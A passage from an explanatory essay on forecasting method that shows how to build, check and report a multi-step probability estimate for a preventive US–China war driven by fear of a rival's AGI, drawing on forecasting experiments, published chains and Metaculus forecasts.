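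Multiplying partly protects against this mistake, because a product of probabilities can never be larger than the smallest of them. But the estimates for individual steps can still be too high, because the steps also form a story. By the fifth step, an estimator has spent a while imagining an alarmed government with a workable plan of attack, and an order to carry it out can feel like the natural ending. Yudkowsky worries that people adjust too little for the earlier steps, but a gripping enough story could lead them to adjust too much.

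The wording of a question also affects the estimate. Tversky later developed support theory with the psychologist Derek Koehler, which holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that an event usually seems likelier when its description spells out the cases it includes. In Kaufman's example of the resulting inconsistency, a person gives a 50% chance to "we go to war", and also 50% each to war with Russia and war with China. These numbers cannot all be right unless the only possible war is against both.

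An estimator might likewise give a preventive attack a 3% chance when asked about it directly, but then give 2% to a cyberattack, 2% to sabotage, 1% to a missile strike and 1% to the assassination of researchers. If these exclude one another, the total is 6%. The higher figure isn't necessarily worse, since the list may have reminded the estimator of real possibilities. But a list of reasons why leaders might refuse to attack would probably have lowered the estimate in the same way, so listing only one side biases the estimate toward that side.

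Adding up many routes can make an estimate too high, the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose there are ten routes to a preventive war, each with a true probability of 0.2%, for a total of about 2%. An estimator who never assigns a route less than 1% gets about 10%, whether by simple addition or by the formula for independent routes. Anyone who argues that war is likely because it could start in so many ways is relying on a sum like this, usually without writing it down. The remedy, as with steps, is to add a route only if there is evidence about how likely it is.

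### Experiments on splitting questions

Splitting a judgement into parts has worked well in some settings. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews experiments in which people forecast a series of figures, such as monthly sales. In one from 1990, Edmundson tested a program that made users identify the trend and the seasonal pattern before they forecast. Their forecasts were significantly better than unaided ones and about as good as those from statistical methods. But a forecaster can see a trend and a seasonal pattern in past data, and there is no such series for decisions to attack AI programmes.

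In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) tested a task closer to the fifth step, predicting what another person will decide. In April 2019 they asked 96 people in Spain whether, in the next 30 days, Theresa May would call an election, the head of Coca-Cola would announce a marijuana-based drink, and Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court competition. Participants first gave a direct probability for each event. They then estimated the lowest chance of success at which the person would act, and that person's actual chance of success.

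The researchers combined the last two numbers in four ways. The strictest rule predicts that people act whenever their chance of success is above the minimum they would accept. If a participant thought May had a 60% chance of winning and would want at least 50%, this rule gives a 100% probability of an election. A milder rule divides the chance of success by the sum of the two numbers, which gives 55%. Another uses exponentials to similar effect, and the last allows for the participant's uncertainty about both numbers.

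Gomez and colleagues scored each forecast by the square of its distance from what happened, so lower is better and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. All three milder rules beat the direct guesses, but the strict rule did worse than the direct guesses. Recombining the forecasts improved the scores of the weakest forecasters and worsened those of the best. About half of the recombined forecasts still scored worse than 0.25.

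These results support splitting less strongly than they first appear to. The 288 forecasts concern only three events, so a single surprise could have changed the ranking. The milder rules also pull bad guesses towards 50%, which improves a poor forecaster's score even if it adds no insight. For rare events, the same pull would make estimates far too high. The exponential rule, for example, can never give a probability below 27%, even for someone who is certain to fail and would act only if certain to succeed. This makes it unsuitable for estimating the chance that a government starts a war.

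The failure of the strict rule is more useful because the earlier rule for when leaders attack is also all-or-nothing. The experiment is therefore a reason to try many plausible combinations of values, as in the example with 27, instead of one best guess for each value.

Participants could also revise their direct answer after working through the parts. Most left it alone, but the scores of those who changed it improved by an average of 0.05. They may have been the people with the most room to improve. Still, the result fits one view of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Gomez and colleagues report that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the writer Dan Gardner consider breaking up questions a key part of superforecasters' success.

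Some AI forecasting systems split a question into parts without multiplying the answers. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), one AI agent writes up to five subquestions, and others forecast them without knowing the main question. A final forecast then takes their answers into account. Hiding the main question makes it harder for forecasters to bend a number towards a desired conclusion. A human estimator could do the same, for example by asking a missile specialist, without mentioning preventive war, how long repairs to a data centre would take.

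Superforecasters' step-by-step and overall estimates for a chain about AI have not matched. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their judgements on six premises that together lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070. The median probabilities for the premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. The group's median for the whole sequence was 1%, about five times as high.

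Part of this gap may come from using medians rather than from the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose three forecasters each give 0.8 to a different one of three steps and 0.1 to the other two. Each forecaster's product is 0.8%, but the median for every step is 0.1, and multiplying the medians gives 0.1%. The error could also be in the superforecasters' direct figure, because people tend to call anything unlikely "1%". Nobody will know for decades which figure was closer to the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* still treats the relationship between accuracy over short periods and accuracy over somewhat longer ones as an open question.

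### A chain for AGI by 2043

The best-known long chain about AI is in an essay contest entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). It uses ten steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, to estimate a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

Their first three steps were that someone would invent the necessary algorithms (60%), that AI would be able to learn faster than people do (40%), and that running it would cost less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work (16%). These multiply to 3.8%. The other seven steps, which multiply to about 10%, covered robots, the supply of chips and power, and five things that could derail progress: regulation, delays caused by AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression.

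For the war step, they assumed a 40% chance of a severe war, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and about a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI beyond 2043. That gives a 30% chance of derailment and a 70% chance of avoiding it. For nuclear war between great powers alone, they multiplied a 10% chance of war by a 70% chance of delay to get 7%. They raised their estimates of war because AGI would be near, which is the effect a preventive-war chain is meant to measure. But their figures cover wars fought for any reason, so an estimator can't use them as the probability of a preventive war. Overestimating the chance of war also lowers the final probability in their chain, whereas it would raise the final probability in a preventive-war chain.

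Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection that multiplying ten steps would make anything look improbable. They replied that the same framework gives a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100. That requires an average of around 91% per step, so they were evidently willing to assign high probabilities when they thought the evidence justified them. This is a good answer to the claim that their method could only produce a low result, but it doesn't show that their numbers for 2043 were right.

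Three years later, the early steps look much more likely. AI systems already do many programming tasks for far less than $25 an hour, though none yet does nearly all valuable work. Even Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation implies a probability above 50% by 2043, more than a hundred times the chain's 0.4%.

Raising the probabilities of the early steps doesn't close this gap, because even if the first three steps were certain, the other seven would still limit the result to about 10%. Anyone who accepts Erdil's forecast must therefore think that several of the later numbers were too low as well. Conditioning could explain some of this, since cheap AI that learned faster than people would help to design robots and chip factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they had allowed for this effect, but they may have underestimated it.

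The risk of derailment also depends on timing. If the early steps happen quickly, a war or pandemic has less time to interrupt the rest. A constant risk that adds up to 30% over 20 years comes to only about 9% over five. The steps could also make up for one another, as in the exam example, because better algorithms reduce the computing a given task requires.

2043 is far off, and a war or a long stall could still prove the low estimate right. But so far it looks much too low, even though the people who made it were careful, knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and tried to avoid it.

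### Which way the error runs for preventive war

The usual warning about chains applies when most steps are likely. In the illustrative ranges for preventive war, only the first of the five steps is clearly more likely than not, so moving the estimates for the other four towards 50% tends to raise the result.

The figures below are invented. They assume that an estimator moves every true probability a tenth of the way towards 0.5, so 0.9 becomes 0.86 and 0.01 becomes 0.059.

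| True probabilities of the five steps | True result | Stated result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 33% | 27% |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | 0.66% | 3.2% |
| 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.22% | 0.37% |
| 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.01 | 0.022% | 0.16% |

The result is too low only in the top row, where no step is unlikely. With four likely steps and a rare decision for war, it is too high by a factor of almost five. The third row uses numbers near the middle of the ranges for preventive war, and its result is too high by a factor of 1.6. If the probability of the last step is really 1%, the result is too high by a factor of seven, and nearly all of that error comes from the estimate for that step.

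Failing to condition makes the estimate too low instead. In the earlier example with four worlds, multiplying the average probabilities gave about a fifth of the correct figure. An estimator who made both that mistake and the one in the third row would get about a third of the correct figure. In the fourth row, the two errors would almost cancel and the result would be slightly too high, while an estimator who conditioned properly would get a result seven times too high.

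The likely direction of the error therefore depends on the final event. An estimate for any preventive attack, including covert sabotage, is probably too low, because the last step isn't very rare and the steps share strong common causes. An estimate for a large war between nuclear powers is more likely to be too high, especially if the estimator conditioned the steps carefully but then put the leaders' choice at 5% because 0.5% felt too bold.

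## Checking a finished estimate

The quickest way to find a mistake in a finished chain is to check which event its final number describes. Oscar Delaney, who wrote the numbered premises for IAPS, gave each one a probability, making them one of the few published chains on AI and preventive attack. Delaney gives 70% to China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, 60% to China then sabotaging American AI, and 60% to the United States then backing down, for a product of about 25%.

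### What the 25% measures

Delaney's 25% is the chance that this standoff will slow AI development by at least six months. The sabotage could be anything from a cyberattack on a training run to a nuclear explosion high above the United States, and Delaney thinks the milder actions are much more likely. China could therefore cause the whole delay without an armed attack.

Even Delaney's own description doesn't quite fit the arithmetic. The second premise counts as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months, so the probability of the delay is the product of the first two premises, 42%. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States backs down. The other 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) is the chance that the delay happens but the United States doesn't back down.

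Someone estimating the risk of war would start from the 17%, but a government can refuse to back down without going to war. Delaney suggests that it might keep training AI in hardened underground data centres or across many sites. It might also retaliate with cyberattacks of its own. The chain needs one more step, which is the probability that the confrontation becomes a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths. If that were 10%, the result would be 1.7%, and if it were 30%, the result would be 5%. (Both figures are invented.)

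Delaney's chain also has no end date and no step for whether the United States gets close to superintelligence well ahead of China. Multiplying the 1.7% by the earlier 12% to 44% chance that AGI appears near and one state appears to be in the lead gives 0.2% to 0.7%. That figure still leaves out wars that begin with an attack too weak to cause a six-month delay.

The 60% for sabotage looks high. It covers both having an option that works and choosing to use it, and the illustrative ranges for those two steps multiply to 14% at most. Delaney's condition is somewhat stronger, since it assumes China expects near-total disempowerment, and the list of attacks includes nuclear ones. But IAPS also gives good reasons for China to hold back, including one that Mazarr raises too: there might be no obvious moment to attack. Delaney's main argument for the 60% is that a state will take large risks to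 protect its sovereignty. That explains why China might attack, but not why the attack would probably set its rival back six months.

### Are the premises independent?

Delaney multiplies the figures after "taking these three premises as largely independent", but also calls them conditional probabilities, which can be multiplied without assuming independence. The assumption matters only if Delaney judged each premise by itself. In that case, a note under the third premise gives a reason to doubt the assumption, since China may be less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

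An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the American president is equally likely to be cautious or defiant, and Beijing can tell which. If the president is cautious, China sabotages American AI 80% of the time, and the president backs down after 80% of those attacks. If the president is defiant, both figures are 40%. Both average 60% across the two types of president, as in Delaney's chain. But China attacks more often when the president is likely to back down, so the United States backs down after 67% of the attacks.

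The chance of sabotage followed by retreat rises from 25% to 28%, and the chance of sabotage without retreat falls from 17% to 14%. All four figures include the 70% for the first premise. Neither change is large, so an estimator who doubts Delaney's result should spend more time on the 60% for sabotage than on the remark about independence.

### Low, middle and high

A sensitivity test shows how much a chain's result depends on each of its numbers. The test below uses invented low, middle and high figures for each of the five steps. These figures allow for looser standards than the earlier ranges did. A six-month lead counts as clear, and leaders need only see a serious chance that it will prove decisive. The last step is a decision to start a war between the United States and China, and the period covered runs through the end of 2036.

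| Step | Low | Middle | High | Result if only this step changes | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI looks near | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8% to 1.4% | 10% |
| One state looks clearly ahead | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.8% to 1.3% | 8% |
| The lagging state thinks the lead decisive | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4% to 2.0% | 27% |
| It has military options | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7% to 1.6% | 15% |
| Its leaders choose war | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3% to 3.4% | 40% |
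| **Product** | 0.04% | 1.1% | 12.6% | | |

The high result is about 310 times the low one. This is the product of the ratios of each step's high figure to its low one (1.8 × 1.58 × 4.67 × 2.33 × 10). Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, each step's share of the gap is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of 310. The last step has a ratio of 10 and accounts for 40% of the gap.

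These shares show where more research would help most. Settling the first step at 0.7 would still leave a 172-fold gap between the low and high results, while settling the last step at 0.1 would cut the gap to 31-fold. It therefore makes sense to study how leaders decide on war before reading more forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

However, the shares depend on how wide the estimator made each range. If the last step's range were 0.05 to 0.2, its share would fall to 29%, and the third step would have the largest share, at 32%. An overconfident estimator can make a very uncertain step look unimportant by giving it a narrow range. Asking someone who disagrees to suggest the low and high figures is a useful check before trusting the ranking.

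### When every error points the same way

The range from 0.04% to 12.6% is too wide if the estimator's errors in different steps are unrelated. Suppose each step has a one in ten chance that the right figure is below the low figure. The chance of this happening in all five steps is then one in 100,000. Usually, some figures would be too low and others too high, so the errors would partly cancel.

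There is a rough rule for unrelated errors. Take the logarithm of each step's ratio, square it, add up the squares and take the square root. This gives the logarithm of the ratio for the whole chain. Here that ratio is about 20 instead of 310, and applying the rule separately above and below the middle result gives a range of 0.2% to 4%. (The rule assumes that the errors follow something like a bell curve on a log scale.)

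But errors in different steps can be related even if the estimator has conditioned every step correctly. Someone who underestimates how seriously Chinese leaders take AI will probably set both the third step and the last one too low. If those two steps move together and the others don't, the range is 0.1% to 6%, a ratio of about 55. The full 310-fold range is right only if a single mistake would push all five steps in the same direction.

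Whether the errors in the steps are related also affects the best single number. Suppose that for each step the low figure has a 25% chance of being right, the middle figure 50% and the high figure 25%. If the errors are unrelated, the average result is 1.5%. If the steps are all low, all middle or all high together, the average is 3.7%, more than three times the 1.1% from the chain of middle figures. Nearly all of the increase comes from the chain of high figures, so an estimator who takes that chain seriously can't simply report the middle result.

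### Comparing the result with forecasts of war

An AI-driven preventive war between the United States and China is one kind of war between them, so its probability can't be higher than the probability of a war of any kind between them, provided that both estimates cover the same period and use the same definition of war.

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, MetaculusOutlooks and TomL (2021) asked *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* In November 2025 the combined forecast of 575 people was 15%. At a constant yearly risk, that is about 17% over the ten years to the end of 2036, so the difference in time periods matters little.

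The high chain's estimate of 12.6% is below this ceiling but still hard to believe. Fear of a rival's AGI would have to cause about three-quarters of all expected wars between the two countries, leaving only about four percentage points for Taiwan, accidents and everything else. The estimate also covers only attacks by the lagging state. If Burdette and Demelash are right that the leading state is more likely to attack, the two routes together would total at least 25%, well above the ceiling. The middle chain's estimate of 1.1% is much easier to accept, because it would account for only about one in fifteen expected wars.

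War over Taiwan alone could account for most of the probability the ceiling allows. In Metaculus' *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond* (2022), 1,260 forecasters gave a 65% chance that the United States would respond to an invasion with military force. Combined with a made-up 20% chance of invasion, that gives a 13% chance of fighting between the United States and China, without considering AGI. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that such a war could easily come before either government takes AGI seriously, and that many AI forecasts ignore this possibility.

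The ceiling is uncertain. Metaculus showed 9% for the same question earlier, when 433 people had taken part, and the high chain would have been incompatible with that forecast. The page with the 15% forecast also lists a question about a war before 2050, for which the forecast was also 15%, although a longer window should carry more risk. Only 60 people had answered the 2050 question, so the match probably reflects a different and smaller crowd.

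Forecasts from different platforms can also conflict. The essay on Taiwan quotes odds from Manifold, a prediction market, of 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% for one before 2030. Multiplying 37% by the 65% chance of an American response gives a 24% chance of fighting before 2030, which is hard to reconcile with a 15% chance of war before 2035. Some of the fighting might be too limited to count as a war, but the Manifold figures also look too high. The essay's author bet against the 22%, and *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by October 2026 American officials thought an invasion before 2028 was unlikely. The officials cited delays in China's military preparations and China's hopes for Taiwan's 2028 election. The risk could rise after the election if the pro-independence party wins again.

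An estimator can reject the 15%, but must then say how much higher the total should be. Most of the forecasts date from before AI's rapid progress in 2026, which is a reason to raise it. Jia's *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* offers a reason to lower it, presenting the Chinese scholar's view that the two countries will compete intensely but that the risk of war is low.

Estimates of other events need other ceilings. The Metaculus page gives a 1.5% chance of nuclear conflict between any of the United States, China and Taiwan by 2035, though from only 28 forecasters. The ceiling is higher if the definition covers other pairs of nuclear powers. The page for a question by havlickova.blanka (2021) shows 2% for a war between China and Russia and 12% for one between China and India. A ceiling for war doesn't apply to covert sabotage, which could be common even without any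 wars between great powers.

### Expert surveys

Surveys of experts are harder to use because they often report how many people expect an event rather than how likely they think it is. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 447 experts surveyed for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. More than 40% expect a world war in the next ten years, and 70% think China will try to take Taiwan by force.

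If 40% of people say that they expect a war, and "expect" means a probability above 50%, the average probability across everyone asked could be as low as 20% or as high as 70%. It would be about 20% if those who said yes put the probability just above 50% and everyone else thought war impossible, and about 70% if those who said yes were certain and everyone else was just below 50%. For the same reason, the share of people who expect AGI by 2036, 58%, shouldn't be used directly as the probability for the first step of a chain.

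The survey is also about a different war, since a world war could begin in Eastern Europe, and a war confined to the United States and China might not count as one. Among the respondents who expect a world war, 43% think it would most likely begin over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea. That is about 17% of all respondents, which happens to be close to the Metaculus forecast, but the two figures aren't comparable because the survey figure is a share of people rather than a probability.

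Stares (2025), in *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026*, asks experts about likelihood. The Council on Foreign Relations sent the survey to about 15,000 people and received about 620 replies. Respondents collectively gave a severe crisis over Taiwan in 2026 an even chance, but thought an armed confrontation in the South China Sea unlikely. The Taiwan crisis they rated would draw in the United States, but it could end without fighting. Treating the even chance as a yearly risk of war would imply a 99.9% chance of war over ten years.

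Metaculus is the better source for a ceiling because its forecasts give the probability of a named event by a fixed date. There is little reason to prefer either group for its forecasting skill. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, though all of those questions were short-term.

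### When a step comes true

If the only news is that a step has happened, the estimator changes that step's probability to 1 and leaves the later probabilities unchanged, since they are already conditional on that step.

| What has happened | Result with the middle figures |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1.1% |
| AGI looks near | 1.6% |
| One state also looks clearly ahead | 2% |
| The lagging state also thinks the lead decisive | 5% |
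| It also has military options | 10% |

An estimator could go from 1.1% to 10% this way without changing any opinions, because the original figure already allowed for the rise. At the start, for example, there is a 70% chance that the estimate will rise to 1.6% and a 30% chance that it will fall to zero because AGI never looks near in the window. The average of these is 1.1%, the same as the original estimate. If the average were higher, the estimator should raise the estimate at the start.

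Usually, though, the estimator also learns something from how a step happens. If AGI first looks near in 2035, little time remains for the other steps, and their probabilities should fall. If Beijing declares a national emergency over American AI in 2028, the estimator learns much more than the fact that the third step has happened, and may also have to raise the probability of war.

Evidence can also change the probability of a step without settling it. Suppose AGI looks near and the United States is clearly ahead, so that the middle result is 2%. Satellites then show China dispersing its nuclear weapons. The estimator thinks they would show this 50% of the time if Chinese leaders thought the lead decisive and 10% of the time if they didn't. Using the middle figure of 0.4 for the third step, the new probability is

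(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 77%

The final result rises from 2% to 3.8%. The estimator should then ask whether dispersal affects any later step. Dispersal might make Chinese leaders feel safer and so less willing to attack.

Years in which nothing happens are also evidence, but usually weak. Suppose the 70% chance that AGI will look near is spread evenly over the ten years, at seven percentage points a year. If three years pass and AGI doesn't look near, 21 of the original 100 points are ruled out. That leaves 49 out of 79, so the probability falls to 62%, and the final result falls from 1.1% to 1.0%.

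Events outside the chain can matter more than any of this. A war over Taiwan unrelated to AGI would probably disrupt the supply of advanced chips and delay AGI, making the first step less likely. Delaney notes that it could also make attacks on data centres easier to contemplate. But such an attack would not begin a preventive war between the two countries, because they would already be at war. The Taiwan war could therefore make an attack more likely and a preventive war as defined here less likely.

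### Reporting the result

The comparison with war forecasts is a reason to revise the chain before publishing it. The high figure for the last step is the obvious one to lower, because a 30% chance of war assumes very bold leaders if they see only a serious chance that the lead will prove decisive. Lowering that figure from 0.3 to 0.12 reduces the high estimate for the whole chain from 12.6% to 5%.

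If errors in the third and last steps go together, and the other errors are unrelated, the average result is now about 1.2% and the range is about 0.1% to 3%. An estimator who had defended all these invented figures might report the result like this:

*There is about a 1% chance that, before the end of 2036, the state that is behind in AI chooses a war between the United States and China mainly because it fears its rival's AGI. Plausible errors in the steps could put the figure anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. This excludes wars that the leading state chooses, and attacks that do not lead to war.*

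Writing 1.16% would suggest far more precision than the steps can support. The estimator should publish the figure for each step so that readers can substitute their own. The estimator should also explain what the range of 0.1% to 3% means, since readers could otherwise mistake its ends for the lowest and highest possible values.
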